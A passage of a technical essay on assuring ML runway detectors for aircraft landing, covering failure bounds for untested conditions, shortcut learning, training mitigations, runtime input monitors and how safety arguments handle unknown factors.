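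### A bound for untested conditions

In the shadow example, the test set at least contained some shadows. Other conditions may be completely absent from it. Let s be the share of operation that takes place in untested conditions, r the failure rate in tested conditions and f the unknown failure rate in untested ones. The total failure rate is

$$P(\text{failure}) = (1 - s)\,r + s f$$

Since f can't exceed 1, the total is at most

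$$(1 - s)\,r + s$$

With r at 0.1 percent and s at 1 percent, this is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01, or about 1.1 percent.

Almost all of that bound comes from s. A detector that never failed in tested conditions would lower the bound only to 1 percent, while halving s would lower it to about 0.6 percent. If a landing system can tolerate one failure in 1,000 images, s must be below 0.1 percent for this bound to support the claim, however good the test results are.

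The bound assumes that the detector fails every time in untested conditions. Suppose the test set had contained no shadows. At the airport with the hangar, s would be 40 percent and the bound would be about 40 percent, roughly ten times the true rate. A smaller upper limit on f would reduce the bound. If engineers had good reason to believe that a shadow never causes more than 10 percent of detections to fail, the bound would be 4.1 percent. But they could argue this only if they knew that shadows were the missing condition.

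The bound can also be too low if r doesn't apply to a particular airport. The formula is valid only if the tested conditions occur in operation in the same proportions as in the test. If the test set contains some shadows, an engineer might set s to zero on the grounds that every condition has been tested, and conclude that the failure rate is at most 0.2 percent, when it is 4.1 percent at the airport with the hangar. Engineers who don't know the proportions in operation have to use the worst failure rate in any tested condition, which is 10 percent here.

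### Can s be estimated?

For declared parameters, engineers can estimate s from recorded flights. If 30 of 10,000 randomly chosen approach images fall in untested pose cells, s for pose is about 0.3 percent. Estimating s for undeclared factors is harder because the records don't list which of them were present.

Statisticians have a method for a similar problem, estimating how many animals in a forest belong to species that a survey has not yet found. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If a survey records N animals, and N₁ species appear exactly once, the estimated chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is

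$$s \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

If we removed one animal from the survey, its species would be missing from the rest if that animal was its only member. This is true of N₁ of the N animals.

To apply this to runways, engineers might draw 130 airports at random and sort them by the ground beside the runway. If four types of ground appear at only one airport each, then s is about 4/130, or 3.1 percent, and with r at 0.1 percent the bound is 3.2 percent. The estimate is rough, since another draw might easily have produced two such types or seven, making s 1.5 or 5.4 percent. It also measures a share of airports, so engineers who want a share of landings would have to draw landings at random instead.

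The larger problem is deciding what counts as a type. If engineers distinguish only grass, sand and paving, every type will probably appear several times, and the estimate will be zero. If they treat each airport as its own type, all 130 appear once, and the estimate is 100 percent. Any useful classification lies between these extremes and depends on which features somebody chose. A survey of ground types can suggest how much unfamiliar ground remains, but it gives no information about sensor noise or shadows. Good–Turing counts can therefore help with a factor that engineers have named but not fully explored, but they can't estimate the share of operation affected by a factor nobody has thought of.

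Engineers would also underestimate s if they counted images instead of airports. LARD 2.0 has 30 planned poses for each runway in every source, so even a type of ground found at only one airport would appear in dozens of images. Almost no type would appear in exactly one image, so s would seem close to zero.

### How image quality became a hidden condition

Good–Turing estimates also require a random sample, and the airports in LARD 2.0 aren't one. Bougacha and colleagues dropped 40 of the 300 busiest airports because of poor imagery. While correcting the runway coordinates, they could discard overhead views with missing threshold markings. After rendering, they removed images that had badly degraded markings, implausible bumps in the runway or a camera position inside a hillside. About 110,000 of the roughly 150,000 planned images remained.

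There were good reasons for this. An error of a few metres at a runway corner makes a label unusable, and a runway that ripples because of a faulty elevation model isn't a useful test. But every score on the dataset now has an extra condition attached. It estimates

$$P(\text{failure} \mid z, \text{usable image})$$

where z stands for the declared parameters, and the ODD doesn't mention usable images.

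Whether this matters depends on how else the kept and removed images differ. They may differ in paint wear or terrain. Airports among steep hills may have lost more camera positions, and hills may also make a runway harder to pick out. Testing on unseen airports doesn't help, since the training and test airports went through the same selection.

The selection may also be harmless, because a runway that is blurred in a satellite picture may look ordinary to a camera on an aircraft. A cautious developer could still treat the 40 airports as untested. If those airports had an average share of the landings at the original 300, s would be 13 percent, and with r at 0.1 percent the bound would be about 13.4 percent. That is far too high to be useful, and probably far above the real failure rate, but nothing in the dataset supports a lower figure for those airports.

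The coverage calculation wouldn't show the selection, because when an image drops out, an image from another airport or another source can fill the same pose cell. Bing Maps lost a much larger share of its planned images than Flight Simulator did, but a cell that has lost all its Bing Maps images can still count as covered if it contains a Flight Simulator image.

Cappi and colleagues handled an earlier limit of the image source more openly, by restricting the ODD to clear daylight. Anyone who reads the ODD can see that limit. When they later added Flight Simulator to their generator, they could say the restriction was no longer needed.

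The selection by image quality is harder to declare. A crew can check whether it is daylight, but "airports with good satellite imagery" would mean nothing to them. Engineers would first have to find out what the removed images had in common, then restate the filter as something visible from an aircraft, such as legible threshold stripes or an approach without high terrain nearby.

### Which claims survive

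Suppose engineers discover the shadow's effect after they complete the test and report full coverage. The table shows how this discovery affects the claims they might have made.

| Claim | Does it survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every declared cell contains a test image | Yes | It depends only on the images and the original list |
| The detector failed on these 20 images and passed on the rest | Yes | It is a record of what happened |
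| The failure rate in this cell is 0.2 percent | Only for the test's share of shadows | A different share gives a different rate |
| Short distances are harder than long ones | Perhaps not | Shadows may be more common in the images from short distances |
| Detector A is better than detector B | Only for the test's share of shadows | B is better at the airport with the hangar |
| The detector will do equally well at a new airport | No, unless the share of shadows is similar | The test never measured that share at the new airport |

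The claim about distance can be wrong even though distance is a declared parameter. If 5 percent of the short-distance images have the shadow and none of the long-distance images do, the detector will fail on about 0.6 percent of the short-distance images and 0.1 percent of the long-distance ones. Engineers might conclude that the detector has trouble close to the runway and add more training images from there. If none of those images have the shadow, the extra training may not reduce the failures it causes.

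Engineers can still use the old test results, because a shadow is visible in the images. They can mark which of the 10,000 images have one and calculate separate failure rates. With 10 failures in 100 images, the rate with the shadow is probably between about 5 and 18 percent, if the images are independent. For an airport where 40 percent of images have the shadow, this gives a failure rate of roughly 2 to 7 percent. This estimate is imprecise, but even its low end is well above the 0.2 percent in the original report. Engineers can't do the same for a factor that appears in neither the images nor their records, such as a change in the camera's software between two batches of flights.

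## What can be done about factors nobody listed?

Developers can't add a factor to the ODD until somebody has noticed it, but they can make failures from unnoticed factors less likely. They can train the detector to rely less on cues that may change, limit operation to conditions close to the tested ones, or monitor the detector in flight. Only some of these measures work on factors that nobody has named.

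### Training that weakens a cue

Varied training images weaken a cue by including cases where it is misleading. If some runways in the data lie in sand or snow, grass predicts a runway less reliably, and nobody has to list the types of ground. But the images have to include the rare cases. Suppose 2 percent of airports have sandy ground. A random draw of 16 airports, the number in the first LARD training set, has a 72 percent chance of including no sandy ones. With 130 airports the chance falls to about 7 percent, although the expected number of sandy airports is still only two or three.

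The detector trained on all five image sources in LARD 2.0 had the best average score, which fits this explanation. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), provides similar evidence for lighting. It compares networks that estimate an aircraft's offset and heading from the centreline of one simulated runway. A network trained only on afternoon images had a squared error of 3.3 in the afternoon and 68.9 at night. One trained on morning, afternoon, overcast and night images had errors of 3.7 in the afternoon and 15.7 at night. A network trained only on night images did worse at night, with an error of 21.6, but the network trained on all four conditions had four times as many training images. All the images show the same airport, so the comparison provides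 no evidence about ground or buildings.

Engineers can also randomise the background by giving each training image a different ground texture in a simulator or pasting the runway onto a new scene. The ground then no longer helps to predict where the runway is. Runways and look-alikes must get their backgrounds from the same pool. If engineers edit only the runway images, the seams and odd textures will predict a runway, and the detector may learn them as a new shortcut.

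Group-based training changes the goal of training instead of the images. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, so a small group has little influence. The group-based version minimises the loss of whichever group does worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the detector's weights and L_g for the average loss on group g. Suppose 98 percent of the training images show grass and 2 percent show sand. One detector has a loss of 0.05 on grass and 1.5 on sand, and a second has 0.10 on grass and 0.20 on sand. Ordinary training selects the first because its average loss is lower, 0.079 against 0.102. Group-based training selects the second because its worst group loss is lower, 0.20 against 1.5.

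The method needs labels that show which images each shortcut affects, as Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*. Engineers could group images by airport, which LARD already records, without having to name the ground as a shortcut. However, the worst group might be an airport with inaccurate runway corner labels, and training would concentrate on fitting them.

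| Training method | What engineers must name first | What it may leave unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Varied airports and image sources | No individual factor | Cues that nearly all of them share |
| Randomised backgrounds | The region outside the runway | Tyre marks, camera effects |
| Background masking | The region to keep | Cues inside that region, camera effects |
| Group-based training | The factor, or a stand-in such as the airport | Differences within a group |

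### Does masking remove useful context?

Background masking hides the surroundings or discourages the network from using them. In flight, a runway detector can't hide everything except the runway, because software would have to find the runway first.

Sun and colleagues avoid this problem in robotics by using masks only during training. A separate network scores the relevance of each part of the image from 0 to 1, and training penalises the robot's control network when its attention doesn't match those scores. In operation, the control network receives the whole image.

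The method was also tested on a real robot arm, with irrelevant objects added to the scene. With 30 attempts per condition, it raised success at assembling a drawer from 30 to 67 percent and at assembling a lamp from 20 to 53 percent. It also raised success in familiar scenes by 6 to 10 percentage points. But the tests did not remove context that the robot needed, so they don't show whether masking is safe for a distant runway.

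A 3-kilometre runway at the far end of LARD 2.0's approach cone fits into a box of roughly 7 by 16 pixels, about 0.01 percent of the image. A tight mask would leave the detector little more than a hundred pixels to learn from and would remove the taxiways and control tower, which may be the best evidence at that range.

A mask could therefore widen with distance, keeping the airport layout at long range and only the runway and its edges at short range. Engineers would then have to declare that the detector depends on that layout. Sun and colleagues warn that their masks may fail where relevance is ambiguous, as it is around a distant runway. Their method also compares attention over a grid of image patches. If each patch were 16 pixels wide, a 7-pixel runway would share its patch with the grass, and the penalty couldn't distinguish attention to the runway from attention to the grass.

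### Limiting where and how the detector operates

Developers can leave a shortcut in the detector and narrow the ODD to conditions where the shortcut still works. This usually requires a named condition that the crew or the aircraft can check, such as the sun being at least 10 degrees above the horizon. A broad restriction can sometimes exclude unnamed factors too. For instance, reducing the maximum distance from 6 to 3 kilometres makes the runway twice as wide in the image at that distance, which may make the detector rely less on the runway's surroundings, but the crew then gets help from the system later in the approach.

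Using the same camera equipment in development and operation controls many factors at once. In *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)*, Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues (2020) recommend collecting data with equipment as close as possible to that used in operation, and validating the system on data from the actual equipment. This keeps the lens, noise, sharpening and compression similar without anyone having to list all their effects on the image. Where the equipment differs, they ask developers to identify the differences and estimate their effect. Synthetic images can't come from the real camera, so developers who train on LARD would still need flight images for validation.

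The software that prepares the images also has to stay the same. In Paul and colleagues' study, software crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converts the camera's picture to greyscale, averages the 16 brightest pixels in each 16-by-16 block and adjusts the overall brightness. The networks receive only the resulting 8-by-16 grid of values. Changing any of these steps could alter every input, so Paul and colleagues require identical processing in development, qualification and operation.

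Approving airports one by one limits the detector's exposure to unfamiliar ground and buildings. Each approval applies to a particular airport, camera and detector version, and can require a lot of testing. To show with 95 percent confidence that the detector misses the runway on fewer than 1 percent of approaches to one airport, developers need about 300 independent approaches without a miss. For 260 airports, that is 78,000 approaches. A simulator could supply that many, but the results would apply only to the airports as they appear in the simulator.

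### An approved airport can change

An approval reflects the airport as it was at the time of the test. The airport may later change, sometimes in ways that are easy to anticipate, while its name and the ODD stay the same.

| Change | Possible effect on the image | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Resurfacing | Darker paving, fresh paint, no tyre marks | Test again before using the system there |
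| Snow | White ground, hidden markings, a less distinct runway edge | Test winter conditions separately or exclude them |
| Construction | Cranes, bare earth, closed taxiways, then a new building and its shadow | Review the plans and test again when work ends |
| New camera or image software | Different noise, colour, sharpness or compression | Test again at a sample of all approved airports |

The airport operator plans resurfacing months ahead, so developers can schedule a test. Snow can arrive overnight, so developers need a rule in advance for when the detector's approval stops applying. A new building is harder to handle if it is outside the airport, because it may not occur to anyone to report it.

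A new camera affects every approved airport at once. Developers could mount the old and new cameras on one aircraft and compare them during the same approaches, which would keep the runway, weather and aircraft position almost identical. But even an unchanged camera can collect dirt or go out of focus, so images still need to be checked in flight after approval.

### The DLR monitor

Dario and colleagues distinguish monitors by what they check: whether conditions satisfy the ODD, whether an image resembles the training data, or whether the model's internal activity or output looks abnormal. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) combined the first two checks and flew the resulting monitor on a drone. The drone stood in for an air taxi, and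 its detector looked for people on the landing site rather than for runways.

The declared limits were an altitude of 20 to 50 metres, a speed of up to 10 metres per second, a camera angle within 10° of vertical, and a geofence, a boundary on the map that the drone must not cross. The geofence had much the same effect as approving a single airport. It kept the drone over a small area with a fairly uniform background, where unforeseen features were less likely.

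A second monitor calculated four properties of each image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the grey levels are) and the share of pixels that lie on edges. It compared them with fixed limits and with their distribution in the training images. To judge the properties together, the researchers used the Mahalanobis distance

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^T \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

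where x holds the image's properties, μ their training averages, and Σ how they vary together. Suppose brightness and edges usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.9. An image 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a distance of about 1.5. If it is equally far above average on brightness but below average on edges, the distance is about 6.7. Neither value is extreme, but the combination is. The software trusts a detection only if both monitors accept the image.

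Torens and colleagues made 12 flights in October 2022 over mannequins, some deliberately outside the declared limits. They labelled 587 randomly chosen images.

| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Within the declared limits | 0.96 | 0.87 |

This is good evidence for enforcing declared limits. It would have been surprising if the detector had done as well at 80 metres or with the camera tilted by 45°. But with a recall of 0.87, it still missed about one mannequin in eight within the limits, so passing these checks did not make a detection reliable.

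On the last flight, the researchers put three layers of transparent tape over the lens, while altitude, speed and camera angle stayed within their limits. Brightness, saturation and entropy were similar to their values without the tape. Only the edge measure clearly changed, with a maximum of 0.01 on the taped flight and a minimum of 0.1 on the comparison flights. A threshold between these values would have caught the blur even if nobody had listed tape as a factor.

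Torens and colleagues still had to choose the four properties to measure, including edges, which they did after interviewing experts. Without edges, the monitor would probably have missed the blur. A lighter smear could also fall between the two groups, and a runway approach over water or snow may have few edges even through a clean lens.

The drone could hover while someone checked a warning, but an airliner on approach can't. Its crew would have to take over or abort the landing, so frequent false alarms would carry risks. Torens and colleagues had not yet connected their monitor to the autopilot. The idea isn't limited to drones. An earlier paper, *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021), describes a flight-tested runway system whose design included a detector of unusual inputs.

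### Why familiar images can still cause failures

A large difference from the training data is a useful warning. Lindén, Forsberg and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the robustness of ML models to out-of-distribution data through similarity analysis*, found that it correlated with the drop in average precision on unseen data. One of their two measures builds on the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares features that a pretrained network extracts from two sets of images:

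$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

The first term compares the average features of the two sets, and the second compares their spread. The other measure, based on the Kernel Inception Distance, compares features without assuming they follow a bell-shaped distribution. Lindén and colleagues calculate both measures relative to a baseline set of familiar images.

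Developers could use such a measure to decide which new airports to test first. It is less suitable for judging a single frame because it compares sets of images. A rare factor may also barely change its value. If a shadow shifts an image's features by a distance d and appears in 2 percent of images, the average moves by 0.02d and the first term is 0.0004d². If the shadow appears in 40 percent of an airport's images, the term is 0.16d², or 400 times as large.

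A correlation over whole datasets also doesn't rule out failures on individual images. Dario and colleagues describe unfamiliarity as only a rough proxy for error, since a model can succeed on unusual images and fail on ordinary ones. Shortcuts make failures on ordinary images likely. Suppose 2 percent of the training runways have no grass border, and the detector has learned to rely on grass. A monitor may accept another runway without grass because it resembles some of the training images, but the detector may still miss it.

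The change can also be too small for the monitor to detect. Resurfacing removes the tyre marks from a runway but doesn't change the sky, fields or buildings, so the brightness and edge count of the whole image may stay almost the same. A monitor that uses the detector's internal features could miss a change in threshold stripes if the detector has learned to ignore them, because its features may be almost the same with and without the stripes.

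Checking the detector's output over time can catch a box that jumps around or disappears between frames. It is less useful when a misleading cue persists across frames. For example, a detector that mistakes a grass-lined road for a runway may place a stable box around the road for the whole approach.

### How the FAA report treats unknown conditions

Paul and colleagues, from GE Aerospace and GE Vernova, build a safety argument for a hypothetical system that lines an aircraft up with the runway centreline after touchdown. The FAA sponsored the work, but the report isn't FAA policy. The system is assigned Design Assurance Level A, the strictest level, because its failure could be catastrophic.

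The argument has to establish three properties. "Intent" means that the requirements capture what the users want. "Correctness" means that the system meets the requirements under foreseeable operating conditions. "Innocuity" means that anything in the system that the requirements don't call for has no unacceptable effect.

Paul and colleagues define foreseeable conditions as all known normal and abnormal conditions, but expect them to be "unbounded" for most practical purposes. A network may therefore receive a normal input that was absent from its training data and produce a wrong output. Paul and colleagues call this acceptable behaviour for a model and not necessarily a fault, but treat it as a failure condition if it could cause a failure elsewhere in the system.

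They conclude that requirements on the network and its input filter can't control such errors, and that other parts of the system may have to detect them. The argument then requires developers to mitigate every identified failure condition, either in the network component or downstream. According to a footnote, however, it is hard to prove that developers have identified them all.

In the example, three cameras on the nose and wings feed three separate perception units. The flight management system must announce a failure if all three units disagree for 10 consecutive cycles. Paul and colleagues present this design as a simple illustration and say others are possible. Because the rule depends on disagreement, the system would not announce a failure if the same shadow misled all three units in the same way.

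Some of their other requirements cover only what developers already know. The training data must include all known variations that can affect the output, except deliberate attacks. The input filter is supposed to reject data whose nature has changed, for example after a sensor update. But the report leaves open how to define abnormal inputs for such a filter, how to test whether data represent a complex environment, and how to detect model failures reliably in operation.

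### A record for missing tyre marks

Once engineers find a new factor, they need to record why they believe it matters and what they decided. In an invented example, a detector misses the runway on 1 of 40 approaches to an approved airport before resurfacing and on 9 of 40 afterwards. Engineers suspect the missing tyre marks, but the paving is also darker and the paint is new. They run a paired test in a simulator, using one approach to each of 130 airports that were not in the training data. They set the largest acceptable change at 2 percentage points.

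| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Factor | No visible tyre marks in the touchdown area |
| Scope | Current detector version, one simulator, clear daylight, 1 to 3 kilometres |
| Evidence | Removing the marks loses 13 detections and gains 1, a net loss of 9.2 points (90% interval 4.7 to 13.8) |
| Control edit | Erasing the marks and redrawing them loses 1 detection and gains 1 |
| Decision | Declare tyre marks as a parameter with the values "visible" and "absent", and exclude "absent" for now |
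| Operating rule | Don't use the system for three months after resurfacing, then inspect the runway for marks |
| Training change | Remove the marks from half of the training runways and add skid marks to some roads |
| Retest | At 130 further airports, removing the marks loses 2 detections and gains 1, a net loss of 0.8 points (rough 90% interval −1.4 to 3.0) |
| Status | Invariance not shown, so the exclusion stays |

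The retrained detector has probably improved, but the interval still extends beyond the 2-point margin. If the proportions stayed the same, engineers would need about 410 airports to bring the interval within it. If they lifted the exclusion before then, they would have to treat landings on freshly resurfaced runways as untested in the earlier bound on the failure rate.

They also have to repeat the older tests, because removing tyre marks from the training images may have made the detector rely more on something else. They have to check for false detections on roads with skid marks too. Flying a few approaches to real resurfaced runways would test whether the simulator's paving is realistic enough.

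The original failure may also have another cause. Misses at the resurfaced airport rose by 20 percentage points, more than twice the average loss in the simulator. The detector may rely on tyre marks more at that airport than at most others, or the darker paving and new paint may have contributed. The engineers should test those two changes separately before they close the record.
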